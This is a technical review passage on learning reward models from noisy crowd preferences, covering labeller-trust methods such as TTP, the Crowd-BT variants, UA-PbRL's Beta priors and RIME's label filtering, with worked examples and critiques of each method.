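Chen and colleagues maximised the likelihood of the accuracy model directly. They alternated between improving the item scores and improving the accuracies, holding the other set fixed each time. This procedure can also get stuck on a poor solution, so they recommend starting with $q_k = 1$ for every labeller if the average labeller does better than guessing. If the crowd has many reversers, they suggest starting from each person's results on a few check questions. To keep the scores finite, they give each item one fictitious win and one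 fictitious loss, as in Newman's prior.

*Deep learning from crowds* (2017) simplifies the estimation further by adding a "crowd layer" to the end of a neural network, with a separate mapping for each annotator from the network's output to that person's labels. Ordinary gradient training then fits these mappings and the network together, without EM.

### How trust changes during training

Hosseini and colleagues' method, TriTrust-PBRL (TTP), does much the same with a single number per labeller. It keeps the PEBBLE training loop and changes only the loss for the reward model:

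$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k \sum_{(A,B)\in D_k} \big[\,y\log\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta) + (1-y)\log\big(1-\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta)\big)\big].$$

$D_k$ is the set of pairs that labeller $k$ answered. If every $\alpha_k$ is 1, this is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Gradient descent adjusts the trusts and the reward together, using

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\alpha_k} = \sum_{(A,B)\in D_k}\big[\sigma(\alpha_k\Delta) - y\big]\,\Delta.$$

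Suppose every pair has a gap of 1 and labeller $k$ picks the higher-scoring clip a fraction $p$ of the time. The average gradient per label is then $\sigma(\alpha_k) - p$, so gradient descent moves $\alpha_k$ toward the value where $\sigma(\alpha_k) = p$. That value is 2.2 for someone who agrees with the reward 90% of the time, 0 for a guesser and $-2.2$ for someone who agrees 10% of the time. The trusts separate because labellers agree with the reward at different rates. Once $\alpha_k$ is negative, an answer of "$B$ is better" raises the reward of $A$.

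A labeller who always agrees never reaches a balance, and their trust would grow without limit, just as the reward gap did for unanimous votes. There is also no natural scale, because doubling all the trusts and halving all the rewards leaves the loss unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues therefore replace $\alpha_k$ in the formula with

$$\bar\alpha_k = \frac{\tanh(\alpha_k)}{\max_j|\tanh(\alpha_j)|},$$

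which always lies between $-1$ and 1 and has a magnitude of 1 for at least one labeller.

They also weight each labeller's share of the reward loss in proportion to $|\tanh(\alpha_k)|$. Suppose this is 0.8 for the reliable labellers and 0.1 for a guesser. Without the weights, an answer from the guesser would move the reward an eighth as much as an answer from a reliable labeller with the same prediction error. With the weights, it would move the reward a sixty-fourth as much. This matters early in training, when a guesser's trust has only partly shrunk. The reward updates hold the trusts constant and the trust updates hold the reward gaps constant, so the weights don't distort the trusts.

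### Why reward and trust can flip together

If the sign of every reward and every trust is flipped, each product $\alpha_k\Delta$ stays the same, and so does the loss. With three reliable labellers and one who reverses everything, the trusts $(1, 1, 1, -1)$ with the true reward fit the labels exactly as well as $(-1, -1, -1, 1)$ with the negative of the true reward. No amount of data of this kind can show which solution is correct. Somebody would notice an upside-down ranking of documents, but training a robot on the flipped reward would push it towards the worst behaviour it could find.

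Whether TTP reaches the right solution depends on the start of training. Hosseini and colleagues set the final layer of the reward network to zero, so that all reward gaps start at zero, and give every labeller the same small positive trust. The first update is then roughly an ordinary Bradley–Terry step in which all labellers count equally. If more labellers are reliable than reversed, the reward moves in the right direction. Labellers who agree with it then gain trust, which pushes the reward further in that direction. If reversed labellers outnumber reliable ones, the same process leads to the flipped reward, and the reliable labellers end up with negative trust.

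Hosseini and colleagues tested this without a robot, on artificial trajectories whose true reward they knew. Each labeller answered 256 pairs that nobody else saw. A run counted as correct if the learned reward had a correlation above 0.5 with the true one. These are the rates over 200 runs per crowd:

| Crowd | Large random start | Zero start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 18% | 100% |
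| 3 reliable, 1 reversing | 36% | 100% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversing | 62.5% | 0% |

They then tried all 66 mixtures of ten labellers. When reliable labellers outnumbered reversers, about 99% of runs with the zero start found the correct orientation, compared with about 57% with the large random start. The zero start did about as well as chance when the two groups were equal in size, and failed when reversers outnumbered reliable labellers. Guessers had little effect, though a large number of them could make the result less clear when reliable labellers and reversers were nearly equal in number. "Reliable majority" therefore means more reliable labellers than reversers, even if reliable labellers make up less than half of the crowd.

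The comparison makes the usual alternative look worse than it is. An ordinary network's initial reward gaps are at most about 0.5 in these units, while the large random start used 1.4. With gaps up to 0.5, training still succeeded in at least 92% of runs for every crowd in which reliable labellers outnumbered reversers. Hosseini and colleagues' explanation for the failures is also incomplete. They say that a large random start points the reward in an arbitrary direction, but that alone should give a success rate near 50%, and the rate for one crowd was 18%.

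Partial reversal was less of a problem. When the fourth labeller reversed only weakly, the learned trust was negative but closer to zero. When that labeller reversed a random half of the answers, the learned trust was near zero, which is correct because such answers contain no information. The reward had the right orientation in every run with the zero start.

The surest protection against a flipped reward is an outside check using questions with obvious answers. A flipped reward gets most of these wrong, so even a few would expose it. Hosseini and colleagues leave such checks to future work.

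### Results on simulated robots

The policy experiments used two tasks from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated arm manipulation, and two from DMControl, a benchmark of mostly simulated locomotion tasks. On three of the four tasks, Hosseini and colleagues compared TTP with plain PEBBLE and with RIME and MCP, two methods that handle suspect labels one at a time, without regard to who gave them. Four simulated labellers each judged a separate set of pairs. Each result is an average of ten runs.

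With three reliable labellers and one reverser, the methods differed widely. On Sweep-Into, where the arm pushes an object into a hole, TTP reached about 85% success, while SAC trained on the true reward reached 100%. RIME finished at roughly half of TTP's rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. On Cheetah-Run, TTP earned a return of about 800, while RIME, its closest competitor, earned at most 570. On Door-Open, TTP kept a high success rate while PEBBLE's fell sharply. When a guesser replaced the reverser, the gaps narrowed. All methods learned Sweep-Into to some extent, and TTP's lead on Cheetah-Run appeared only in the second half of training.

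Hosseini and colleagues did not compare TTP with RIME or MCP on the fourth task, Walker-Walk. They used it to test different mixes of labellers and numbers of labels, with five labellers and five runs per setting. With 500 labels, two reliable labellers and three guessers produced a return of 263. Replacing one guesser with a reverser raised the return to 533, because TTP can invert a reverser's answers but cannot use a guesser's. The pattern held in three of four matched pairs, with an average gain of 98 at 500 labels. It had disappeared by 3,000 labels.

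Another experiment on the same task compared TTP with the accuracy model, using two reliable labellers, two who guessed and one who reversed every answer. TTP maintained a return of about 950. The accuracy model learned more slowly, levelled off around 850 and dropped to roughly 700 near the end. Without the extra weights on the reward loss, TTP levelled off at about 550. The accuracy model can represent these three types of labeller exactly, with $q_k$ at 1, 0.5 and 0, so its return was presumably lower because it is harder to fit by gradient descent. Labellers who occasionally make mistakes on obvious pairs would better test which model describes people correctly.

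These results show that knowing who gave each label helps when one labeller in four reverses every label. They are weaker evidence about ordinary crowds. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that RIME and MCP were not designed for labellers who reverse their labels, and a rival method used the labellers' identities only in the one Walker-Walk crowd. All the labellers were programs with a fixed type, and a real crowd probably contains far more people who are 75% accurate than people who are wrong on purpose.

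Giving labellers separate pairs also raises a theoretical problem. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the data determine the rewards and trusts, apart from their sign and scale, if labellers judge enough of the same pairs. In the robot experiments, no two labellers judged the same pair. If each labeller also saw different trajectories and every trajectory had its own free score, the sign could flip for each labeller separately. The shared network connects the labellers, because fitting one person's answers changes the rewards of clips that others have judged. Hosseini and colleagues say that this is a feature of training and that their proof doesn't cover it. Having labellers judge a few pairs in common would reduce the risk of sign flips with little extra work.

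### TTP puts no prior on trust

TTP fits $\alpha_k$ by gradient descent, with no prior on $\alpha_k$ in its losses. The starting value of 0.01, the tanh and the rescaling all restrict trust, but none of them represents how much evidence there is about a labeller. The resulting trust is a single number, so a labeller with two answers and one with two hundred can have the same value.

A prior on $\alpha_k$ would be easy to add. For example, a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds $2(\alpha_k - 1)^2$ to the loss. If every pair again has a gap of 1, a labeller who agrees with the reward on 2 of 2 pairs gets a trust of 1.12, and one who agrees on 20 of 20 gets 1.74. Without the prior, both values would keep growing.

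A prior centred on positive trust also breaks the tie between the two orientations, because it favours the solution with fewer reversers. A prior like $\mathrm{Beta}(90,10)$ does the same in the accuracy model. Both priors make the assumption that most labellers are reliable an explicit part of the model, and neither helps when that assumption is false.

### Several answers to the same pair

A simpler method is possible when labellers judge the same pairs. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) has every labeller answer every question and combines the answers before training the reward model. A choice of $A$ counts as $+1$ and a choice of $B$ as $-1$. If errors are independent and each side is better equally often, the average product of two labellers' answers is $(2q_i - 1)(2q_j - 1)$, which is the earlier relation between agreement and error rates.

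Three labellers with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 60% have average products of 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. These products are enough to recover their strengths of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. For larger crowds, Chhan and colleagues take the weights from the leading eigenvector of the table of covariances between labellers, which is the pattern that best explains who agrees with whom. A weighted vote then gives one label per pair. In the example, the first labeller would outvote the other two combined. An eigenvector has no fixed sign, so this method also needs most labellers to be reliable.

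Chhan and colleagues simulated 100 crowds at each of three sizes, from 7 to 15 people, most with error rates between 15% and 40%. The weighted vote was more accurate than a plain majority vote in about 90% of cases, though usually by less than 4 percentage points. It helped most when skill varied widely within the crowd. They then trained policies on three locomotion tasks, using a crowd of 15 chosen because the weighted vote was about 4 points more accurate. The weighted vote led to higher returns on all three tasks, but the difference was smaller with a crowd in which the two votes were about equally accurate. The average returns leave out the two best and two worst of ten runs. In some cases, the method can also identify a minority with different aims.

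The obvious drawback is cost. With 15 people, 1,500 answers cover only 100 pairs.

*Batch Reinforcement Learning from Crowds* (Zhang and Kashima, 2021) introduces Deep Crowd-BT, which needs fewer repeats. It keeps the accuracy formula but estimates a separate reliability for every answer. A small network computes this reliability from the labeller's identity, the identities and answers of others who labelled the same pair, and the current reward model's prediction. An answer from a usually accurate labeller can therefore count for less if trusted labellers disagreed with it.

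The experiments used recorded play from four Atari games and 2,500 simulated labellers, each with an accuracy drawn from $\mathrm{Beta}(7,3)$. The model does not use this distribution as a prior. No labeller answered more than 20 questions, so even if the correct answers were known, the standard error on a typical labeller's accuracy would be about 10 percentage points, which is a good reason to borrow information from other answers. Players trained with Deep Crowd-BT scored higher on two of the games than players trained with the standard model or a majority vote, and they learned faster on all four.

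A network that uses the reward model's own prediction to judge an answer may learn to discount answers that contradict the current reward, including correct ones, and so leave the reward's errors uncorrected. Zhang and Kashima first fit the reward as if every label were right, which gives the prediction some basis before the network uses it.

### When reliability depends on the question

All the models so far except Deep Crowd-BT treat a labeller as equally reliable on everything. Suppose someone is right on 95% of grasping clips and 55% of walking clips, and answers equal numbers of both. A single reliability estimate would be 75%, so each answer would multiply the odds by 3. The correct factors are 19 for the grasping answers and about 1.2 for the walking answers.

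One solution is to let trust depend on the situation $s$, as in $\sigma(\beta_k(s)\,\Delta)$. Hosseini and colleagues describe two attempts. Czempin and colleagues (2025) learned such a function together with the reward, from a fixed data set of one-step decisions. They assumed that nobody reverses answers, and they used a set of trusted labels to decide which version of the model to keep. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied the problem inside the PEBBLE loop but supplied the expertise functions themselves, leaving open how to estimate them from answers. Learning a function for each person takes far more labels than learning one number. If each person gives only a few dozen answers, the data can probably support no more than separate Beta counts for two or three broad kinds of clip.

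Reliability estimates can also guide which pair to label next and who should label it. Chen and colleagues make both choices together. Giving someone a pair whose answer is nearly certain tests the labeller, while giving a trusted labeller an uncertain pair improves the ranking. They report reaching 90% of the best accuracy on real data at 3% of the full labelling cost.

Erskine and colleagues choose only which questions to ask. After each episode, their system computes how likely each action was to be the best, and asks the trainers about the actions where this is least certain. In a simulator of blood glucose control, this kept three virtual patients in the healthy range for 54%, 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50%, 70% and 80% for randomly chosen questions. In a taxi game with many good routes, it made almost no difference. The trainers were simulated. The learner stored its values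 in a table of states, and such a table would not scale to the continuous movements of a robot arm.

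## Beta priors on how often a trajectory is preferred

A preference label depends on two unknown probabilities: the labeller's accuracy and how often people would prefer a given trajectory. Xu and colleagues put a Beta prior on the second in Uncertainty-Aware PbRL (UA-PbRL), which doesn't require knowing who gave each label. The method learns a distribution over each trajectory's reward from a fixed set of comparisons, then uses that distribution to train a cautious policy.

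### Reward as the log-odds of beating an average trajectory

The Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards, so somebody has to choose where zero is. Xu and colleagues set the average reward of the trajectories to zero. A trajectory $\tau$ with reward $r$ then beats an average one with probability

$$\varphi(\tau) = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+1} = \sigma(r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r = \log\frac{\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

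The reward is the log-odds that a trajectory would be preferred to an average one. It is 0 for a trajectory that would be preferred in half of such comparisons, 1.39 for one preferred in 80%, and 2.94 for one preferred in 95%.

It is easier to state a prior belief about a win rate than about a reward, but the fit needs a prior on the reward. The usual rule for changing variables gives

$$p_0(r) = p_0(\varphi)\,\frac{d\varphi}{dr} = p_0(\varphi)\,\varphi(1-\varphi).$$

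The extra factor is there because equal changes in $\varphi$ produce larger changes in reward near certainty. Moving $\varphi$ from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the reward, while moving it from 89% to 99% adds 2.50. The second change covers about six times as much of the reward scale, so the density is lower there.

If the prior on $\varphi$ is $\mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$, the prior on the reward is proportional to $\varphi^{\alpha}(1-\varphi)^{\beta}$. This is exactly the likelihood of $\alpha$ wins and $\beta$ losses against an average trajectory. With $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is Newman's prior of one fictitious win and one fictitious loss. UA-PbRL differs by giving every trajectory its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The MAP objective is then

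$$\max_{r}\;\prod_{i,j}\sigma(r_i-r_j)^{\omega_{ij}}\;\prod_i \varphi_i^{\alpha_i}(1-\varphi_i)^{\beta_i},$$

where $\omega_{ij}$ is the number of times labellers preferred $\tau_i$ to $\tau_j$. The first product is the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood and the second is the prior.

### What the prior does to a winning record

The effect is easiest to see when every opponent is average. With $w$ wins and $l$ losses, the objective for one trajectory is $\varphi^{\alpha+w}(1-\varphi)^{\beta+l}$, which peaks at

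$$r = \log\frac{\alpha+w}{\beta+l}.$$

The table gives the result for four records with $\alpha=\beta=1$, along with the standard deviation of the posterior on each scale:

| Wins–losses | Reward | Standard deviation of $\varphi$ | Standard deviation of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | 1.39 | 0.16 | 1.39 |
| 30–0 | 3.43 | 0.03 | 1.30 |
| 1–1 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| 10–10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.44 |

With the prior, a trajectory with thirty wins and no losses gets a much higher reward than one with three wins and no losses, whereas maximum likelihood would make both rewards infinite. The two trajectories with equal wins and losses get the same reward, and only the width of the posterior distinguishes them.

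In the last column, the reward is almost as uncertain after thirty straight wins as after three. Unanimous votes rule out low rewards but don't determine how high the reward is, because trajectories with rewards of 4 and 6 would both win nearly every time.

### Where α and β come from

Xu and colleagues call their prior "informative" because they learn it from the preference data. The simple version starts every trajectory at $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ and adds one to $\alpha$ for each win and one to $\beta$ for each loss.

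Counting votes works when the same segments recur often, as they do in a small grid world. Two recordings of a real robot arm are never identical, so almost every segment would have only one or two votes. For continuous tasks, a neural network takes a segment as input and outputs $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Similar segments get similar outputs, so the network can in effect pool their votes.

The network trains by variational inference, which searches a convenient family of distributions for the one closest to the true posterior. For one trajectory, it maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

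$$w\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log\varphi] + l\,\mathbb{E}_q[\log(1-\varphi)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p\big).$$

Here $q$ is the network's Beta distribution, $p$ is the prior $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. The first two terms favor a $q$ that makes the votes probable, and the last penalizes a $q$ that is far from $p$.

For a segment with three wins and no losses, the bound is $-3$ if the network leaves $q$ at $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$. At $\mathrm{Beta}(4,1)$, the votes contribute $-0.75$ and the divergence subtracts 0.64, so the bound is $-1.39$. At an overconfident $\mathrm{Beta}(10,1)$, it falls to $-1.70$. The best choice is $\mathrm{Beta}(4,1)$, which is also what counting gives. In general, a network that could treat every segment separately would reproduce the counts, and any difference from them comes from pooling across segments.

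For each loss, the published formula subtracts $\log\varphi$, whereas this one adds $\log(1-\varphi)$, the log-likelihood of a loss. This may be a misprint, but if the formula is implemented as printed, ten wins and ten losses cancel and leave $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$, the same prior as for a segment that was never compared. A segment with one more loss than wins would have no best $q$, because the bound could grow without limit.

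The vote terms also appear in the formula as expectations, but the code has to sum them over a segment's votes. If it averages them, ten votes have no more influence than one, and the prior no longer represents how much evidence there is.

### The update rule and its theorem

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in hand, UA-PbRL finds the rewards by repeating one formula. Write $s=e^{r}$ for a trajectory's strength. If it has beaten opponent $j$ on $w_j$ occasions and lost to it on $l_j$, its new strength is

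$$s' = \frac{\dfrac{\alpha}{s+1}+\displaystyle\sum_j \dfrac{w_j\,s_j}{s+s_j}}{\dfrac{\beta}{s+1}+\displaystyle\sum_j \dfrac{l_j}{s+s_j}},$$

and its new reward is $\log s'$. The factor $s_j/(s+s_j)$ is the probability that the opponent would have won, so a win that the current rewards made unlikely counts for more. This is Newman's update for a uniform prior, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in place of his two ones. When all opponents are average, every denominator is $s+1$ and cancels, and the formula gives $(\alpha+w)/(\beta+l)$ after a single step.

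Otherwise the reward assigned to a trajectory depends on which trajectories it is compared with. With $\alpha=\beta=1$, a trajectory that wins all three of its comparisons gets a reward of 0.47 if the other trajectories have rewards of $-2$, and 2.86 if they have rewards of 2.

Xu and colleagues prove that the iteration reaches the maximum of the MAP objective from any starting point, whenever a maximum exists. Their proof, which follows Newman's, shows that updating a single trajectory's reward raises the posterior unless that reward is already the best one given the others. A maximum exists as long as every $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is positive, because the fictitious games connect each trajectory to the average one, so no chain of real wins between trajectories is needed. The logarithm of the objective is also strictly concave, so there is only one maximum.

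The theorem also assumes that the average reward is zero, but the update does not enforce this. If $\alpha=\beta=1$ for every trajectory, the average of $\varphi$ at the solution is one half, which is a slightly different condition. It seems safer to think of zero as the reward of a fictitious reference opponent than as the average of the data.

A more practical assumption in the proof is that the rewards are updated one at a time, each using the latest values of the others. Updating them all at once may be faster, but the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose labellers prefer $A$ to $B$ in three comparisons out of four and there is no prior. The correct reward gap is $\log 3$, about 1.10. If both rewards start at zero and are updated together, the gap alternates between 2.20 and 0 indefinitely. If $B$'s update uses $A$'s new reward, the gap is correct after one pass.

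Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, show that this is a general risk. Newman's iteration can fail to converge when it updates all strengths simultaneously, for example if the outcomes depart substantially from the Bradley–Terry model, as conflicting preferences may well do. One-at-a-time updates always converge once they are close to the solution. This analysis assumes no prior. A uniform prior makes the alternation die out in the example above, but it is unclear whether it always would. UA-PbRL's reward network trains on batches of 64 segments, so it matters whether segments in the same batch are updated simultaneously or one at a time.

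Convergence can also be slow. In Newman's tests with the uniform prior, it took from 82 iterations, for photographs with about 54 comparisons each, to 6,000, for football teams with about 2,200 plays each. A likely reason is that one fictitious win and one fictitious loss only weakly constrain the overall level of the rewards when each team has thousands of real results. Robot segments usually have few comparisons, so convergence should be faster.

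### A distribution of rewards from an unfinished calculation

The update produces one reward per trajectory, and only for trajectories in the data set. UA-PbRL needs a reward for every state and action, with a measure of uncertainty, so it trains a network on the updated values:

1. A causal transformer, a network that reads a sequence in order and sees only what has come so far, outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t$ for the reward at each time step.
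2. The system draws a random reward for each step from these normal distributions and adds them up, with later steps discounted, to get a starting value $\hat r^0$ for the whole trajectory.
3. It applies the update $K$ times, which moves $\hat r^0$ to $\hat r^K$.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference $(\hat r^K-\hat r^0)^2$.

Repeating this for several random draws gives several values of $\hat r^K$. Xu and colleagues say the variation among these values provides information about the width of the posterior. They acknowledge that the values vary because $K$ steps may stop short of the solution. By their own theorem, all the draws would converge to the same value if the iteration ran long enough.

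They argue that larger $\alpha$ and $\beta$ leave less variation after the same number of steps. This happens in some cases. For a trajectory with one win and one loss against opponents whose reward is 2, one update near the solution leaves about 21% of the initial spread when $\alpha=\beta=1$ and about 5% when $\alpha=\beta=10$. But after three updates, 1% or less is left in both cases. With average opponents, one update removes the spread completely whether the record is 1–1 or 10–10, although the true posterior standard deviations are 1.14 and 0.44. The leftover spread measures how fast the calculation converges, which is related to the amount of evidence but depends just as much on $K$.

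The loss in step 4 also favours a standard deviation of zero, whether or not the iteration has finished. Suppose the solution is 1.39 and two draws start at 0.39 and 2.39. If the updates take each draw halfway, the targets are 0.89 and 1.89, and each draw contributes 0.25 to the loss. A network that always output 1.39 would have no loss. Yet Xu and colleagues' trained models produce wider reward distributions in sparsely compared regions, so something else must maintain the spread. It may be the network's dropout layers, which switch off random units, or training may end before the standard deviations have shrunk. A more direct approach would be to take the width from the Beta posterior, as in the table above, and train $\sigma_t$ to match it.

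### The same votes count twice

A prior normally represents what is known before the data arrive. UA-PbRL learns its prior from the preference labels and then multiplies it by the likelihood of the same labels. With the counting version and average opponents, the reward becomes

$$r = \log\frac{1+2w}{1+2l},$$

as if each labeller had answered twice. Three wins out of three now give $\log 7$, about 1.95, instead of 1.39. For ten wins and ten losses, the standard deviation of $\varphi$ drops from 0.10 to 0.08.

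Counting each vote twice weakens the prior, which is meant to keep a few comparisons from having too much influence. For example, if one trajectory won all three of its comparisons and another won 25 out of 30, their rewards under the uniform prior are 1.39 and 1.47, so the well-tested trajectory ranks first. When the votes count twice, the rewards are 1.95 and 1.53, and the barely tested trajectory ranks first instead.

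The neural version may count votes more than twice. Its Beta network has a "regularizer weight" of 0.1. If this weight multiplies the divergence term, as seems likely, the penalty for moving away from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ is a tenth of its usual size, and each vote counts ten times in the prior. The likelihood counts each vote once more, so without pooling between segments, three wins would give a value of $\log 34$, about 3.53, which is higher than the value for thirty straight wins under the uniform prior.

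Learning a prior from data can be reasonable. Statisticians often fit one Beta distribution to a whole collection of items and use it as the prior for each item. With a thousand items, each one's own results have very little influence on its prior. A network that pools votes across segments offers some of the same protection. If the network is smooth, a segment's prior comes mostly from votes on similar segments, which adds useful information missing from the segment's own record. But the objection applies in full if the network is flexible enough to memorise each segment's votes, because it then reproduces the counts. Xu and colleagues test a version of UA-PbRL with a uniform prior, but that comparison can't separate the benefit of pooling from the effect of repeated votes.

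One remedy is to divide the segments into, say, five groups and train one Beta network per group, using only comparisons that don't involve that group's segments. The prior for a segment then comes from its group's network, which was trained without that segment's votes. This requires training five small networks instead of one, but no extra labels.

### What the counts leave out

The likelihood takes the strength of opponents into account, but the counts in the prior do not. This makes the double counting worse for trajectories that had an easy draw. For three wins out of three:

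| Opponents' reward | Reward with uniform prior | Reward with counted prior |
|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 2.86 | 3.05 |

With the counted prior, beating three weak opponents earns more than beating three average ones does under the uniform prior.

More labels would not solve this. An ordinary prior has less influence as votes accumulate because its $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, whereas a counted prior grows as fast as the evidence. Suppose a trajectory has a true reward of 1, and half of its opponents have a reward of 2 and the other half $-2$. It beats an average trajectory 73% of the time, but it wins only 61% of its actual comparisons. The likelihood can recover the reward of 1 from these results. But the counted prior concentrates more and more tightly around $\varphi = 61\%$, so the combined estimate of the reward settles at about 0.63, even with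 unlimited votes and known opponent rewards.

The counts also don't record who voted. Under a uniform prior, three wins give $\mathrm{Beta}(4,1)$ even if two of the votes came from someone who always guesses. Without the guesser, the record would be 1–0 and the reward $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the data show who gave each label, the likelihood can include a reliability estimate, with the accuracy or trust formula replacing $\sigma(\Delta)$. The update rule would then no longer apply, and gradient descent would have to replace it. The objective would still have a single peak with fixed positive trusts, but could have several with the accuracy formula. The prior would also need to come from something other than raw vote counts, because those include the guesses.

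Finally, both kinds of uncertainty go through the same two numbers. With mean $m$ and total count $n=\alpha+\beta$, the variance of a Beta distribution is

$$\frac{m(1-m)}{n+1}.$$

Scarce labels make $n$ small and conflicting labels bring $m$ close to one half, and both widen the distribution. The standard deviation of $\varphi$ is 0.163 after three wins and no losses, and 0.167 after three wins and three losses, so the width alone doesn't show whether a trajectory has few labels or conflicting ones.

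Conflicting votes widen the distribution of $\varphi$ but narrow the distribution of the reward, because a split shows that the reward is close to zero. The reward's standard deviation is 1.32 after ten unanimous votes and 0.60 after five votes each way. A policy that avoids uncertain rewards would therefore avoid a disputed trajectory less than the width of $\varphi$ suggests.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), a study of reward models for language models, separates the two sources of uncertainty. It trains several models, each of which outputs a distribution that represents how much people's preferences vary. Disagreement among the models shows where data are lacking. Training several models takes more computation, but a user can see which kind of uncertainty is high and decide whether more labels would help.

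### From people's backgrounds to uneven comparison counts

The motivation for the method changed between versions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a workshop paper, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2024) motivate it by observing that individuals' diverse backgrounds make their preference signals random. The 2025 version keeps the main parts (a MAP objective with an informative prior, a generative reward model and a risk-sensitive policy) but attributes the uncertainty to some trajectories having far fewer comparisons than others.

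The later explanation fits the mathematics better, because the total count in a Beta distribution measures the amount of evidence. It also fits the way Xu and colleagues built their data. They drew pairs uniformly from recordings of a careful policy and a risky one. The careful policy kept producing the same segments, so each collected many comparisons. Noise made the risky policy's segments vary, so each variant collected few. In one grid world, a tenth of the segments had three comparisons or fewer, and the most common one had 1,277. For a segment that wins about half its comparisons, the standard deviation of $\varphi$ is about 0.20 with three comparisons and 0.014 with 1,277. These counts reflect how common a segment is in the recordings, not whether people found it hard to judge.

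Xu and colleagues also varied the share of labels favouring the risky route, from 60% to 70% and 80%. The gap in expected reward grew while the difference in variance stayed fairly stable, and they conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from the data set. The evidence is modest because randomness in the answers barely changes over that range, with the standard deviation of a single vote falling from 0.49 at 60% to 0.40 at 80%. A test that held the number of comparisons constant and moved the split from unanimous to even would show much better whether the uncertainty comes from the data set or from randomness in the answers.

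The change matters to anyone applying the method to labellers who disagree. Suppose a hundred people compare a fast, jerky movement with average ones, and fifty prefer it. With a uniform prior, the movement's reward is 0 with a standard deviation of only 0.20, whereas the 2024 explanation suggests that the method would mark it as uncertain. Further votes that split the same way would narrow the standard deviation more. The model then rates the movement as average with high confidence, though it may be excellent to half the people and unacceptable to the rest. Xu and colleagues accept this limit in the 2025 paper, where they assign data with mixed objectives to a different method, Distributional Preference Learning. A successor, *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*, returns to differences between user groups and again uses an informative Beta prior.

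A Beta distribution can represent disagreement between people, but then it has to describe the people. Let each labeller have a personal probability of choosing $A$ over $B$, and let $\mathrm{Beta}(a,a)$ describe how these probabilities vary across an evenly divided crowd. Two answers from the same person to the same pair then match with probability

$$\frac{a+1}{2a+1}.$$

If people repeat their own answer 80% of the time, $a$ is 1/3 and the distribution concentrates near 0 and 1, as it should for people with firm, opposing views. If they repeat it only half the time, $a$ is infinite and everyone is guessing. Unlike the uncertainty in UA-PbRL, this spread doesn't shrink as more people answer. Estimating it requires repeated questions and labeller IDs, but the Uni-RLHF labels that Xu and colleagues also used to test UA-PbRL lack the IDs.

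## Detecting, correcting and damping suspect labels

Without labeller IDs, a method can only check a label against the other labels in the data. If most labels favour clips in which the robot stays upright, a label that favours a fall looks suspect. The reward model learns such patterns, so some methods compare each label with the model's prediction and drop or reverse those that strongly disagree with it. Others use every label but limit how much a wrong one can change the learned reward.

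### How RIME keeps, drops and flips labels

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) designed *RIME* for scattered mistakes rather than for labellers who reverse every answer. It scores each label by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label and the reward model's prediction. For a label that marks one option as better, the score is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model currently gives to the reported answer.

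| Model's probability for the reported answer | Score |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 5% | 3.00 |
| 0.1% | 6.91 |

RIME keeps labels that score below a moving threshold, flips those that score above a fixed threshold of $3\ln 10$ (about 6.9), and leaves the rest out of the current update. It therefore flips a label only when the model assigns the reported answer a probability below 0.001. A label with a 5% chance scores 3.0, so RIME either keeps it or leaves it out, depending on the moving threshold.

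The filter relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorise odd ones. For a while, wrong labels should therefore have higher scores than correct ones. To decide how high is too high, Cheng and colleagues suppose that no correct label scores more than $\rho$. The model then gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$ and every wrong answer at most $1-e^{-\rho}$, so a wrong label scores at least

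$$-\ln(1-e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln\rho + \tfrac{\rho}{2}.$$

If $\rho = 0.5$, correct answers have a probability of at least 61%, and wrong labels score at least 0.93.

This argument separates correct labels from wrong ones only if $\rho$ is below $\ln 2$, which means that the model already favours the correct side of every pair. It therefore gives no guarantee early in training, when the model most needs help. In practice nobody knows which labels are correct, so RIME sets $\rho$ to the highest score among the labels it used in the previous update. It also adds a margin, and the full threshold is

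$$\tau = -\ln\rho + \tfrac{\rho}{2} + \beta_t\, s,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training. The margin is there because new behaviour from the policy can give correct labels high scores too. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $s = 0.8$, the threshold starts at 3.3 and falls to 1.7. The label with a score of 3.0 would count at first and drop out later. RIME scores all stored labels again at every update, so a dropped label can also return.

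In tests with 30% wrong labels, the threshold settled at 0.97 (a probability of 38%) on the locomotion task Walker and at 0.71 (49%) on the robot-arm task Button Press. By the end of training on Button Press, the filter was removing nearly every label that contradicted the model.

The score doesn't account for how common errors are. If the reward model gives a label a 5% chance, the label's probability of being correct under the accuracy model is 32% when 90% of all labels are correct, but only 11% when 70% are. A prior on label reliability, such as a Beta distribution fitted to double labels, would account for this difference, and the label could then count for 32% or 11% of a vote instead of none.

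### Warm starts and results

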